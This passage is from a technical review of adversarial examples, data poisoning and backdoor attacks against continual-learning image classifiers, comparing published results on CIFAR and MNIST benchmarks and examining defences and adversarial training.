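On CIFAR-100, the standard gradient attack MI-FGSM reached the target in 21.64% of cases, averaged over all ten model versions, ten targets and nine methods. SAE reached it in 50.07%. On ImageNet-100, the averages were 20.84% for MI-FGSM and 29.71% for SAE. When the researchers removed SAE's additions and used only the first model's gradients, the CIFAR-100 rate was again 21.64%. Restoring the guidance from the public model raised it by 21.18 points. Much of the standard attack's weakness after updates therefore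 seems to come from fitting the first model too closely.

These averages include the first model, which the attacker had. Without it, SAE's success rate over both datasets drops from 39.9% to 35.45%. These two figures imply a success rate of about 80% on the first model, so the rate fell by more than half once the model began to learn new classes.

When success is averaged over ten model versions, the rate on any one version can be at most ten times the average. The CGNC attack averaged 0.17% on CIFAR-100, so it can't have worked on more than 1.7% of images even with the first model. It hardly worked even before the updates, so they can't explain its low average. SAE's reported average lead of 31.28 points over existing attacks comes partly from comparisons with attacks this weak.

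Plain fine-tuning trains on each new task with no protection against forgetting. SAE averaged 9.38% on CIFAR-100 under fine-tuning, but an attack that worked on 94% of images with the first model and on none afterwards would get about the same score. None of the seven attacks exceeded 10% with this method on either dataset, so all of them could have failed completely after the first update. Liu and colleagues suggest that forgetting is the reason, which fits the tendency of unprotected models to label nearly everything as one of their newest classes.

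### Some old classes are much easier targets than others

The success rate also depends heavily on the target. The table below shows SAE's success rates on CIFAR-100, in percent, averaged over the ten versions of each model. It covers Replay, DER, Foster, WA and iCaRL, the five methods for which Liu and colleagues reported results by target.

| Target class | Average of five methods | Lowest | Highest |
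|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 87.20 | 72.64 (Foster) | 99.98 (WA) |
| skyscraper | 77.37 | 62.35 (Foster) | 89.16 (WA) |
| train | 69.86 | 36.24 (Replay) | 99.82 (Foster) |
| palm tree | 65.24 | 13.52 (iCaRL) | 99.46 (WA) |
| table | 52.04 | 24.18 (Replay) | 88.79 (DER) |
| snake | 39.20 | 14.04 (Foster) | 79.73 (WA) |
| road | 37.12 | 23.04 (Foster) | 62.92 (DER) |
| rabbit | 28.03 | 15.40 (Replay) | 46.96 (Foster) |
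| shrew | 25.92 | 10.11 (Replay) | 50.19 (DER) |
| cloud | 18.22 | 3.47 (iCaRL) | 36.76 (WA) |

According to the paper's text, the average is above 50% for every target, but in its table the average is below 50% for five of the ten targets, including cloud at 18.22%.

All ten classes are equally old, so age can't explain the differences between them. Liu and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the degradation of classes during continual learning, not to a weakness in their attack, but this can't be right for every class. Cloud averaged 3.47% under iCaRL, so the attack worked on at most 34.7% of images with any version of the model, including the first, before any forgetting had occurred.

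Attack success varies similarly between target classes on ordinary networks, which do not learn their classes in batches. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) introduced UnivIntruder, one of the six attacks in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and tested it on seven such networks trained on CIFAR-100. UnivIntruder reached the label "bicycle" 93.6% of the time on average and "road" 40.5%, close to SAE's 87.2% and 37.1% for the same classes in Liu and colleagues' study. On a ResNet, the type of network that Liu and colleagues used, UnivIntruder's rates were 95.3% and 14.6%. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* attributes the differences between classes to networks recognising some classes by features, such as colours, that are difficult to imitate with a small change.

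But the content of a class can't explain why the figure for palm tree ranges from 13.52% under iCaRL to 99.46% under WA. Either the training method matters a great deal, or the results vary a lot between training runs, which the table doesn't report.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kim and Lee conclude that old attacks transfer well, but Liu and colleagues conclude that existing attacks often fail after an update. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, adding 30 new classes sharply reduces the success of several attacks. The studies overlap most clearly in their tests of iCaRL on CIFAR-100, which both split into ten groups of ten classes. In these tests, Kim and Lee's PGD attack, made on the first model, succeeded on 70.2% of images, while Liu and colleagues report average success rates of 17.94% for a standard gradient attack and 36.49% for SAE.

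The attacker's goal probably explains most of the difference. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a train so that the first model labels it "bicycle", but the final model labels it "lobster". Kim and Lee would count this as a success, while Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure. Liu and colleagues report that after an update, many altered images are assigned to a wrong class other than the target, while in others the alteration becomes harmless noise again. They excluded untargeted attacks because a large enough change misleads a continual learner anyway, so the two studies agree on this point.

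The universal perturbation makes the task even harder because it has to work on every image, including images of classes that the first model never saw. Kim and Lee's attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image from that image's gradient. If the test images cover all 100 classes, nine-tenths of them come from later tasks. SAE's results would then mostly describe attacks that make the model mistake newer classes for an old one, but Liu and colleagues don't report success by source class.

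Liu and colleagues, however, allowed changes four times as large as Kim and Lee's, which should have made their attack more successful. For the target "skyscraper", SAE's success rate fell from 77.37% at 32/255 to 68.48% at 24/255 and 54.15% at 16/255. Skyscraper is the second-easiest target in the table, and Liu and colleagues quote no rate in the text for 8/255, the budget Kim and Lee used on CIFAR-100. At that budget, a targeted attack on a typical old class might therefore succeed much less often than the reported average of 50.07%.

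The studies also measure success differently. Kim and Lee report success on the final model, among images it classifies correctly, while Liu and colleagues average over all versions and all images. A single experiment could show how much each difference matters. It would make targeted images with the first model, show them to every later version, and record the label each version assigns. The labels would give the untargeted rate, the targeted rate and the version at which the targeted attack stopped working.

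### Does the model have to remember the target?

An attack may seem unable to make a model output "bicycle" if the model has forgotten bicycles. The fine-tuning results fit this idea, and the other eight methods allow a closer test.

*Class-incremental learning*, a 2023 survey that shares its main title with the one cited earlier, measured forgetting for the same nine methods. It used the same code library and also split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. The two studies' average accuracies agree within five points for every method, so it is reasonable to combine their results, as the table below does for CIFAR-100. Forgetting is the fall from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over the first nine tasks and given in points. The other columns are percentages.

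| Method | Forgetting | Accuracy after last task | Standard gradient attack | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.3 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Replay | 50.4 | 41.0 | 13.4 | 37.6 |
| PodNet | 34.0 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 85.3 |
| iCaRL | 33.5 | 49.5 | 17.9 | 36.5 |
| Foster | 28.8 | 53.2 | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| WA | 27.9 | 52.3 | 16.5 | 63.5 |
| MEMO | 20.8 | 58.5 | 21.7 | 52.7 |
| DER | 18.4 | 58.6 | 36.9 | 63.1 |
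| BiC | 17.5 | 50.8 | 19.0 | 53.1 |

WA is Zhao and colleagues' method of shrinking the new classes' weights, and BiC is the score correction from *Large Scale Incremental Learning*. Foster, MEMO and DER add new parts to the network as it learns. This DER isn't the replay method discussed earlier. Liu and colleagues cite the replay method's paper, but they classify DER as a method that expands the network, which the replay method doesn't do.

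SAE tends to succeed more often against methods that forget less. The rank correlation between how little a method forgets and how often SAE succeeds is 0.50, and 0.64 on ImageNet-100, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without PodNet, the correlations rise to 0.81 and 0.90. However, eight or nine methods are a small sample, and leaving out the worst fit after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The forgetting scores also cover nine tasks, whereas all the targets come from the first task.

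PodNet is a large exception. SAE reaches its target 85.3% of the time against PodNet, even though PodNet forgets about as much as iCaRL and ends with a lower accuracy than plain replay. An unusually vulnerable first model isn't the reason, because even if every attack on that model succeeded, the success rate on the nine later versions would still average 83.7%. On ImageNet-100, SAE succeeds 83.89% of the time against PodNet and no more than 33% against any other method. The standard gradient attack is also more successful against PodNet than against any other method, with 44.17% on CIFAR-100 and 68.02% on ImageNet-100.

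A likely reason is that PodNet's features change very little. PodNet trains each new version to reproduce the old version's internal responses at several layers. To test how much features change under several methods, Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, froze the features from the first and last versions of each model, trained a new last layer on all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and compared the accuracies. PodNet's accuracy was 62.9% with the first version's features and 62.6% with the last version's. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to 53.9% for iCaRL and from 60.4% to 52.2% for simple training with a small replay memory. PodNet's internal responses to the same images also stayed similar in most layers.

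If the features stay the same, a perturbation that moved an image toward the features of a bicycle will still do so after nine updates. The model can become worse at recognising real bicycles, because its last layer also has to separate them from 90 new classes. A strong perturbation may still move an image far enough for the model to label it "bicycle", even though the model no longer recognises many ordinary photographs of bicycles.

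DER provides some support for this explanation. It freezes the parts of the network that learned earlier tasks and adds a new part for each new task, so the features the attacker exploited are still there. On both datasets, the standard gradient attack, which relies only on the first model, works best on PodNet and second best on DER. Kim and Han found similarly static features in AANet, AFC and the method from Hou and colleagues' rebalancing paper. Liu and colleagues tested none of these three, so attacking them would be a good check of the explanation.

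Kim and Han's evidence has an important limit because their models learned 500 classes in the first task, which gives a network broadly useful features that need little change. Liu and colleagues' models began with ten. In the survey, PodNet's forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 12.2 points when the first task had 50 classes and 34.0 when it had ten. Kim and Han did find that the features of AFC, another distillation method, improved little when the first task had 100 classes, but they didn't test PodNet or any other method with a first task as small as ten classes.

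PodNet also differs in its last layer, which scores a class by its similarity to the image's features instead of by an ordinary weighted sum. Liu, Liu and colleagues' code, *SAE*, therefore includes separate versions of its networks for similarity-based scoring. These networks may be easier to attack with a universal change at every stage, whether or not their features shift. Attacking each version of PodNet directly would test this. If a new attack on the final model did no better against PodNet than against iCaRL, the static features would be the better explanation.

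Comparing WA with iCaRL weakly tests another mechanism, the bias toward new classes. Correcting that bias should make old labels easier to reach. Both methods use replay and distillation, but only WA shrinks the new classes' weights. SAE does much better against WA than against iCaRL on CIFAR-100 (63.5% compared with 36.5%), but only slightly better on ImageNet-100 (24.1% compared with 21.7%). The standard gradient attack does slightly worse against WA on CIFAR-100. Unlike WA, iCaRL can also classify an image by finding the class whose average features are nearest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the bias.

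An attack can only reach an old label if the model still predicts it, but how well the model remembers the class doesn't determine how often an old attack succeeds. A better test would compare the model's accuracy on each target class after every update with the attack's success rate on that version. To find out whether attacks on old classes keep working longer than attacks on newer ones, an attacker could copy the model after task five, create attacks targeting classes from tasks one and five, and test them on the model after task ten. Both groups of attacks would then face the same five updates.

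### Do existing defences stop old attacks?

On Split CIFAR-100, Kim and Lee tested three defences based on adversarial training. They used the one-step attack, PGD and AutoAttack to make images on earlier versions of the model, then attacked the final model with them. They concluded that none of the defences gave enough protection.

Liu and colleagues tested SAE against four kinds of defence, with "skyscraper" as the only target. Accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and all figures are in percent.

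| Defence | SAE success, Foster | SAE success, iCaRL | Accuracy, Foster | Accuracy, iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial training | 51.3 | 41.3 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Feature denoising | 58.5 | 64.8 | 43.1 | 52.3 |
| Random smoothing | 42.7 | 60.7 | 31.3 | 47.1 |
| Input transformations | 38.5 | 52.7 | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy the least, by about 13 points for each method. It lowered SAE's success by 30 points for iCaRL but by only 11 for Foster. Input transformations and random smoothing lowered SAE's success more for Foster, but they also cut Foster's accuracy by more than half. The accuracies without a defence are higher than in the main experiments, by 12 points for iCaRL, although the attack success rates match exactly. The accuracy column may therefore measure something other than the average over ten tasks, so it is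 uncertain how much accuracy each defence loses. Because skyscraper is an easy target, attacks targeting the other nine old classes might succeed less often under these defences.

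## Can later training data be used to make an old class fail?

Yes. In experiments with small networks, researchers have made a model fail on its first task by altering as little as 1% of the training data for its last task. The effect is often severe on handwritten digits, but on photographs it depends heavily on the kind of attack. In most of these experiments the attack targets an old task, but altered data can also stop a model from learning future classes.

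An attacker can also change the model itself through its training data, rather than altering only a test image as in the attacks discussed so far. Suppose a few of the images labeled "ship" in the fifth task of the running example are really airplanes. Each update on them pushes the model toward classifying airplanes as ships. In ordinary training, thousands of correctly labeled airplanes would counteract this, but a continual learner no longer has them. A replay memory supplies only a few, and a weight penalty slows the change without correcting it.

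Researchers have studied two forms of this attack. A **backdoor** trains the model to give an answer the attacker chose whenever an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so the attacker must alter the test image as well as the training data. **Poisoning that causes forgetting** needs no trigger and makes the model worse at classifying ordinary images of the old class for every user.

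### "False memories" of an old task

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) introduced the idea of planting a "false memory" in a continual learner in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*. (Khan and colleagues later used the same term for test-time errors, which leave the model unchanged.) Umer and colleagues trained a small network with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on five tasks of handwritten digits. In some of the later tasks, they added a small grey square to 1% of the images and gave those images a wrong label. They did not alter the first task's data.

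The table below gives percentage accuracy on the first task. Umer and colleagues put the trigger on up to half of the test images. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming the half with the trigger was otherwise a random sample.

| Benchmark | Poisoned tasks | No poisoning | Poisoned, no trigger | Trigger on half the images | Implied accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
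| Permuted MNIST | 2 to 5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 68.6 | 39 |
| Permuted MNIST | 5 only | 97.8 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 85 |
| Split MNIST | 2 to 5 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 76.1 | 54 |
| Split MNIST | 5 only | 98.1 | 96.4 | 75.1 | 54 |

The model still classifies at least 96% of unmarked images correctly, so it has forgotten hardly anything, despite the paper's title. Instead, the trigger overrides what the model has learned. On split MNIST, the trigger lowers accuracy to close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two digits, even when only the last task is poisoned. On permuted MNIST, poisoning one task is much less effective, and most marked images are still classified correctly.

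On split MNIST, Umer and colleagues found that poisoning only the last task did slightly more damage than poisoning all four later tasks. They argue that this is because the model had fewer false labels to associate with the trigger, but accuracy on marked images is about 54% either way, and the small difference comes from the unmarked images.

Umer and Polikar (2021) extended the attack to generative replay, again on MNIST and with every later task poisoned. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), they made the attack harder to notice. They used a frame around the edge of the image as the trigger, too faint for a person to see, and put it in 1% of the last task's data and in no earlier task. They attacked EWC, online EWC, synaptic intelligence (SI) and two forms of generative replay, on benchmarks that included CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a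 set of photographed house numbers. Accuracies on the first task are again in percent.

| Benchmark | Setting | Methods | Normal model | Poisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | domain-incremental | EWC, online EWC, SI | 87–88 | 10–14 |
| Rotated MNIST | domain-incremental | generative replay | 95–97 | 11 |
| Split MNIST | domain-incremental | generative replay | 96–98 | 45–46 |
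| Split SVHN | domain-incremental | generative replay | 55–63 | 14–15 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | domain-incremental | generative replay | 80–81 | 34–40 |
| Rotated MNIST | class-incremental | generative replay | 73–80 | 8–10 |
| Split MNIST | class-incremental | generative replay | 84–95 | 43–44 |

These figures mean the attack succeeded almost completely. Umer and Polikar left images of the target class unmarked, so even a perfect attack would leave about 10% accuracy on a task with ten classes and about 50% on a task with two equally common classes. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it would leave only about 25%, because the attack marked the ones, which are roughly three times as common as the zeros. On CIFAR-10, where the first task is airplane and automobile, the attack caused 99% to 100% of the marked automobiles to be misclassified.

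The table compares a poisoned model with a normal one, so some of the drop may not come from the trigger. If the poisoned CIFAR-10 model got almost every automobile wrong and scored 40% and 34% with the two forms of generative replay, it must have classified about 79% and 68% of the unmarked airplanes correctly. The old task was therefore largely intact with the first form and perhaps somewhat damaged with the second.

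The attacker also needs more access than "1% of an unrelated task" suggests. Against generative replay, Umer and Polikar inserted marked images from the first task into the last task's data, so the attacker needs images of the old classes. The class-incremental split MNIST attack made the model mistake one old digit for another, so it doesn't show whether a trigger could as easily make the model confuse an old class with a new one.

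### Do backdoors survive later training?

Umer and colleagues wrote that the model wouldn't forget the misinformation over time, because the mechanism that protects old knowledge would protect the backdoor too. Their experiments didn't test this, because they always poisoned the last task and no clean training came afterward.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested whether backdoors planted in the first task survive training on clean later tasks. Ordinary backdoors faded. In one example on CIFAR-10, the trigger at first made the model mistake a dog for a cat, but three standard attacks stopped working on that image at the second, third and fourth tasks. The attacks faded less on average. With Learning without Forgetting, the three attacks succeeded 73% to 75% of the time over the five tasks, so none of them can have failed completely on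 more than one task.

A backdoor fades because later updates change the weights that respond to the trigger, but these updates change some weights more than others. Guo and colleagues followed 200 neurons that mattered most to the first task and 200 chosen at random. Over four more tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random ones by 0.36. A backdoor tied to the important neurons survived, while one tied to random neurons began to fail at the second task. Continual learning therefore helps preserve a backdoor, as Umer and colleagues expected, but only if the backdoor depends on the same weights as the knowledge the model retains.

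Guo and colleagues based two attacks on this finding. One uses tampered training code that affects every task, and the attacker never sees the data. The other requires control over the training of a single task, which the publisher of a pretrained model would have. They tested this second attack on six continual learning methods, three image benchmarks and two kinds of network. Its success rate averaged about 90% and never fell below 82%. Ordinary accuracy dropped by about 5% or less on average.

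Starting the attack at a later task made little difference. In tests with EWC and a replay method, the attack's success rate fell by less than two points on average with each further task, whichever task the attacker had poisoned. A backdoor planted when a class is new can therefore remain once the class is old.

### Forgetting without a trigger

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, made a model forget one chosen old task and keep the others. Their attacker adds noise to all the images of the newest task and leaves the labels correct. A second network learns to produce this noise by simulating the victim's training. It is trained to raise the error on the chosen task without changing the model's answers on the other old tasks. The attack requires the training data of every task and a copy of the model, which is far more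 access than a contributor of images would normally have.

On permuted MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy on the first task from 90.3% to 60.1% for EWC and from 91.0% to 51.9% for SI. With random noise instead of the attack, accuracy was 86.6% for EWC and 91.5% for SI. Accuracy on the newest task stayed at about 96%, so someone checking only that task would not notice the attack.

The results on split MNIST are much weaker. For EWC, the attack reduced accuracy on the first task from 43.2% to 38.3%, but random noise also lowered it to 41.3%. Accuracy on that task was already worse than guessing before the attack, so the learner had little left to forget. The attack was also less selective. With SI, attacking the first task lowered accuracy on the fourth task by 13 points and raised it on the third by 12.

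Of the researchers covered here, only Han and colleagues attacked two old tasks of different ages, which provides a small test of whether age matters. The older task was not easier to erase. On permuted MNIST, the first task lost 30 points with EWC and the second lost 39. With SI, the losses were 39 and 40 points.

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) extends work that Li and Ditzler began in 2022, and needs to alter far fewer images. It compares two ways of poisoning the fourth and fifth tasks to reduce accuracy on the first. The cruder method inserts mislabeled images from the first task. The subtler one, a clean-label attack, slightly changes images from the later task and keeps their correct labels. The attacker chooses the changes so that training on these images moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabeled old images would. A person checking the data would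 see a normal ship labeled "ship", even though training on that image makes the model worse at recognizing airplanes.

The table shows accuracy on the first task, in percent, for generative replay with 3% of the later data poisoned.

| Benchmark | No poisoning | Clean-label attack | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 84.7 | 22.4 |
| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 68.0 | 8.9 |
| Split SVHN | 71.0 | 65.0 | 20.1 |
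| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 71.9 |

Wrong labels did far more damage on the first three benchmarks. On split MNIST, the model had learned the swapped labels, since a model that had only forgotten the two digits would still guess right half the time, not 8.9%. Both attacks were weak on CIFAR-10, where the clean-label attack lowered accuracy by less than three points even with 5% of the data poisoned. The backdoor in Umer and Polikar's study worked on the same photographs with 1% of the data poisoned, probably because a fixed mark is much simpler for a network to learn.

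Liu and Ditzler's split MNIST results don't clearly support their conclusion that full access to the model makes the clean-label attack stronger. Accuracy after the attack was 65.5% and 65.6% when attackers crafted the images on a substitute network, slightly lower than the 68.0% with full access, and the margins of error are three to four points. All the attackers had images from the first task, which may matter more than access to the weights.

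They also found generative replay more vulnerable than weight penalties, although replay is supposed to remind the model of the correct labels. On rotated MNIST, wrong labels in 1% of the later data lowered accuracy on the first task from 93.3% to 49.6% with generative replay, but only from 63.2% to 60.8% with EWC. The two methods used different networks and EWC started from a lower accuracy, so the drops aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason for such a result is that generative replay uses the previous classifier to label the imitated old images. If training on the fourth task has corrupted that classifier, its mistakes become training labels in the fifth.

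### Attacking the replay memory

A memory of real, correctly labeled images can still be attacked. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an insider who controls only which stored images the model sees again, and who leaves the images, their labels and the model untouched. The insider favours classes on which the model has a high loss, which leaves less rehearsal for the others. The attack limits how many images are replayed and how far their mix of classes departs from that of the memory, because a monitor can check both.

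On CIFAR-10, the stealthier of the attack's two versions cut final accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3% for plain experience replay and from 65.2% to 34.2% for ER-ACE. On CIFAR-100, it cut ER-ACE's accuracy from 44.2% to 23.3%. The losses were mainly on old classes. With ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, accuracy on a task fell by an average of 56.9 points after the model first learned it, compared with 15.2 points without the attack.

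The change in class mix seems too small to explain this much damage. In the more aggressive version, the insider can shift up to 10% of the replayed images from some classes to others. For ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, 95% of the batches used at most 4% of that allowance, which is less than one image in a replay batch of 50, yet accuracy fell to 32.3%. Much of the harm may instead come from which images the insider picks within each class, since the attack favours those with the highest loss and may replay the same atypical images repeatedly. A control without the preference for harmful classes also cut accuracy, to 45.1%, so some of the drop may have yet another cause.

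Sharshar and colleagues also compared their attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. In their test, PACOL reduced average accuracy to 15.8%, much lower than Liu and Ditzler reported. Sharshar and colleagues call the comparison task-incremental, but guessing between two classes would give 50% accuracy, so the models were probably choosing among all ten. If so, the figures can't be compared directly with Liu and Ditzler's.

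### New classes can be the victims too

All these attacks damage something the model has already learned. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, instead poisoned an early task to harm a class the model would learn later. They attacked iCaRL, ER-ACE and DER (here, the method that expands the network) in class-incremental learning on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one class per task.

The most consistent attack tested labels images of one class as a future class. For example, the model might first learn handwritten 2s as "9". When the real 9s arrive, their images and labels are correct, but the model already associates that label with 2s. On MNIST, accuracy on the later class fell for every pair of classes tested, by as much as 62 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell by up to 40 points for DER, and it also fell for the other two methods on all but one class.

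In a second attack, the attacker adds images of a future class to earlier training data under another class's label. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy by 60 points when the attacker poisoned the first class to target the last, so the damage persisted through the eight clean tasks in between. On CIFAR-10, the attack had little effect on DER's accuracy on the later class, but it increased forgetting for all three methods by up to about 25 points.

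These results qualify the explanation that a model does worse on an old class because that class's data are gone. The model learned the later class badly even though all of its data were available. The replay memory may even have contributed by bringing back the mislabeled images along with the genuine ones.

Both attacks replaced the labels or images of an entire task, however, so anyone who looked at a few examples would notice the tampering. Subtler versions that made small changes to the earlier images gave mixed results, and one of them raised iCaRL's accuracy on the later class in five of eight cases. Small changes to the later class's own images brought its accuracy close to zero, but this is ordinary poisoning and doesn't depend on learning in sequence. Kluss and Bunzel also kept the classes in a fixed order, so some of the variation between victims may come from what the classes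 depict.

### What each attack requires

The table below compares the attacks by access, victims and the amount of later training they have survived.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What fails | Clean tasks after the poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar | 1% of the last task's data, and old images if the model uses generative replay | first task, with trigger | none |
| Guo and colleagues | training code, or the training of one task | images with the trigger | up to nine |
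| Han and colleagues | all images of the last task, with access to all earlier data and the model | one chosen old task | none |
| Liu and Ditzler | 1% to 5% of the last two tasks' data, with images of the old task | first task | none |
| Sharshar and colleagues | choice of replayed images throughout training | mainly old classes | none |
| Kluss and Bunzel | all data of one early task | a class learned later | up to eight before the victim class |

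Most of the attacks on old tasks happen at the very end of training. Nobody has shown that forgetting caused by a small share of poisoned data lasts once clean training resumes. It might well last in a model trained with weight penalties, since nothing in the later data would restore the old class, but a model with a clean replay memory might recover.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses when a defence can provably work, depending on how often the attacker poisons tasks, whether each poisoning is limited in size, and whether it shifts the data distribution.

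Han and colleagues argue that the model's owner won't notice such attacks because they have no old data left to test on. That is true in the strictest form of continual learning, but an owner who kept even a hundred test images per task would easily see accuracy fall from 90% to 60%. The same check wouldn't reveal a backdoor, which barely changes accuracy on unmarked images.

### Defences

Liu and Ditzler tested four standard filters for unusual training images. They poisoned 1% of a task's data and let each filter discard up to 5% of the images. On a simplified digit task, a filter that discards the images furthest from the centre of their class removed 98% of the mislabeled poisoned images but only 8% of the clean-label ones. Discarding images at random would have removed 5%. On CIFAR-10, one filter, a one-class support vector machine applied to the network's features, removed 58% of the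 clean-label poisoned images. Liu and Ditzler measured how many poisoned images each filter removed, but not whether performance on the old task recovered.

Guo and colleagues tested two defences against backdoors on CIFAR-10 with Learning without Forgetting. SentiNet looks for a small region of the image that dominates the model's answer, and I-BAU searches for possible triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. But they had first adapted the attack to evade each defence, and they don't report how well the defences work against an attack that hasn't been adapted.

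The class-mix checks in Sharshar and colleagues' study could count as a defence, but the stealthier version of the attack passed them in most tests. Sharshar and colleagues also suggest keeping tamper-proof records of which images the sampler selects, but they haven't tried it. Umer and Polikar, Han and colleagues, and Kluss and Bunzel tested no defences.

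## Does adversarial training protect old classes as well as new ones?

Adversarial training alone does not protect old classes as well as new ones. An adversarially trained network resists attacks fairly well on its newest classes, but loses most of that resistance on a class once it learns others. Keeping a small store of old images only partly prevents this loss. Special training methods narrow the gap, partly by making old classes more robust and partly by making new ones less robust.

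### How attacked images of new classes harm old ones

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image within the budget ε:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε ]

The inner maximum is an attack, usually about ten steps of PGD against the current weights. The outer minimum is a normal weight update on the attacked image with its correct label. In a replay method, the average covers the new task's images and the few in the replay memory.

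In a class-incremental model, an attack on a ship image often raises the score of an old class such as airplane. To learn the new task, the network then has to lower that score. Mi and colleagues show why this speeds up forgetting. With the usual loss, the gradient for the score of a wrong class equals the probability p that the network gives to that class. So if the attack makes old classes more probable,

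p_old(x + δ) > p_old(x)

then an update on the attacked image pushes the old scores down harder than an update on the original image would. Suppose the network gives "airplane" a probability of 2% for a ship photograph and 60% after the attack. The downward push on the airplane score is then 30 times as strong, although the network hasn't seen an airplane.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Mi and colleagues found larger gradients for attacked images than for unaltered ones in all five CIFAR-10 tasks, but their measure combines all classes and doesn't isolate the effect on old ones. Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adeversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, tracked how many attacks on current images caused them to be misclassified into another task. The paper's caption and text are inconsistent about whether a higher value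 means more or fewer of these errors, so the curves are inconclusive.

Training on attacked images from the replay memory has the opposite effect. An attack on an airplane image raises its "ship" score, and training the model to classify the image correctly lowers that score. But with a memory of 200 images, the fifth CIFAR-10 task has only about 25 images of each old class, compared with 5,000 of each new one.

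Kwon and Kim showed the effect of such an imbalance on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When the classes were the same size, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 43.6% to 69.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. When one class had nine times as many points as the other, accuracy under attack rose only from 46.2% to 52.6%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 100% with ordinary training to 93.4% with adversarial training. The boundary had moved into the rarer class's region.

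If this mechanism dominates, adversarial training should make ship → airplane attacks harder and airplane → ship attacks easier, much as the ordinary bias toward new classes does. The studies discussed here can't confirm this because they count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

### Without stored images, only the newest task stays robust

Cho and colleagues, whose measure of robustness forgetting appeared earlier, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five tasks without a replay memory. They used 10-step PGD for training and 20-step PGD for testing, both with a budget of 8/255. After the last task, average accuracy was 18.98% on unaltered images and 16.30% under attack. Robust backward transfer was −72.36 points.

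These figures are consistent with a network that can still classify only the last task, ships and trucks. Its robust accuracy would be 81.5% on that task and zero on the other four, which averages to 16.30%. Its accuracy on the last task before the attack would be 94.9%, which is plausible for telling ships from trucks. This would also mean that the four old tasks had an average robust accuracy of 72.36% when they were new, so the network learned to resist attacks on each task and then lost that resistance.

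The averages alone don't prove this, since the old tasks could have kept a few points each. But Cho and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks throughout training. For nearly all the existing methods they plotted, it collapsed as soon as training moved to the next task, both with and without an attack. The exception was an adversarially trained version of EWC, which kept some accuracy on the first task. However, its average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 8.47%, about half that of plain adversarial training.

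This loss of robustness is mostly ordinary forgetting, so a network with a replay memory allows a better comparison.

### What a replay memory restores

The table below shows accuracies, in percent, from two studies of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. The rows for 500 and 2,000 images are from Cho and colleagues, and the others are from Mi and colleagues. Both studies used a ResNet-18, 50 passes through the data per task, and 20-step PGD at 8/255. Their results without a memory differ by less than one percentage point.

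| Images in memory | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.34 | 15.65 |
| 200 | 28.18 | 17.86 |
| 500 | 34.71 | 19.80 |
| 2,000 | 52.73 | 24.34 |
| 5,120 | 61.88 | 27.28 |
| All data at once | 79.33 | 50.93 |

Adversarial training is still far better than no defence, since undefended replay with 200 stored images ended at 0.27%. But it lowers ordinary accuracy more in a continual learner than in a network that trains on everything at once. The drop was about 21 points with either 200 or 5,120 stored images, compared with 12 points in joint training.

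Stored images also restore ordinary accuracy faster than robustness. With a memory of 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, accuracy before the attack reaches 78% of the joint network's level, but robust accuracy reaches only 54%. This suggests that many of the old images the network now classifies correctly are still easy to attack.

Mi and colleagues' forgetting scores allow a rough check. Suppose the newest task ends with the same accuracy that the earlier tasks had at their best. Then, with five tasks,

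accuracy on old tasks ≈ final average − forgetting / 5

accuracy on the newest task ≈ final average + 4 × forgetting / 5

These formulas give the following estimates, in percent. The last column is robust accuracy divided by accuracy before the attack, which is roughly the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Memory | Tasks | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
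|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | old | 12 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | newest | 93 | 74 | 79 |
| 5,120 | old | 54 | 19 | 35 |
| 5,120 | newest | 92 | 61 | 66 |

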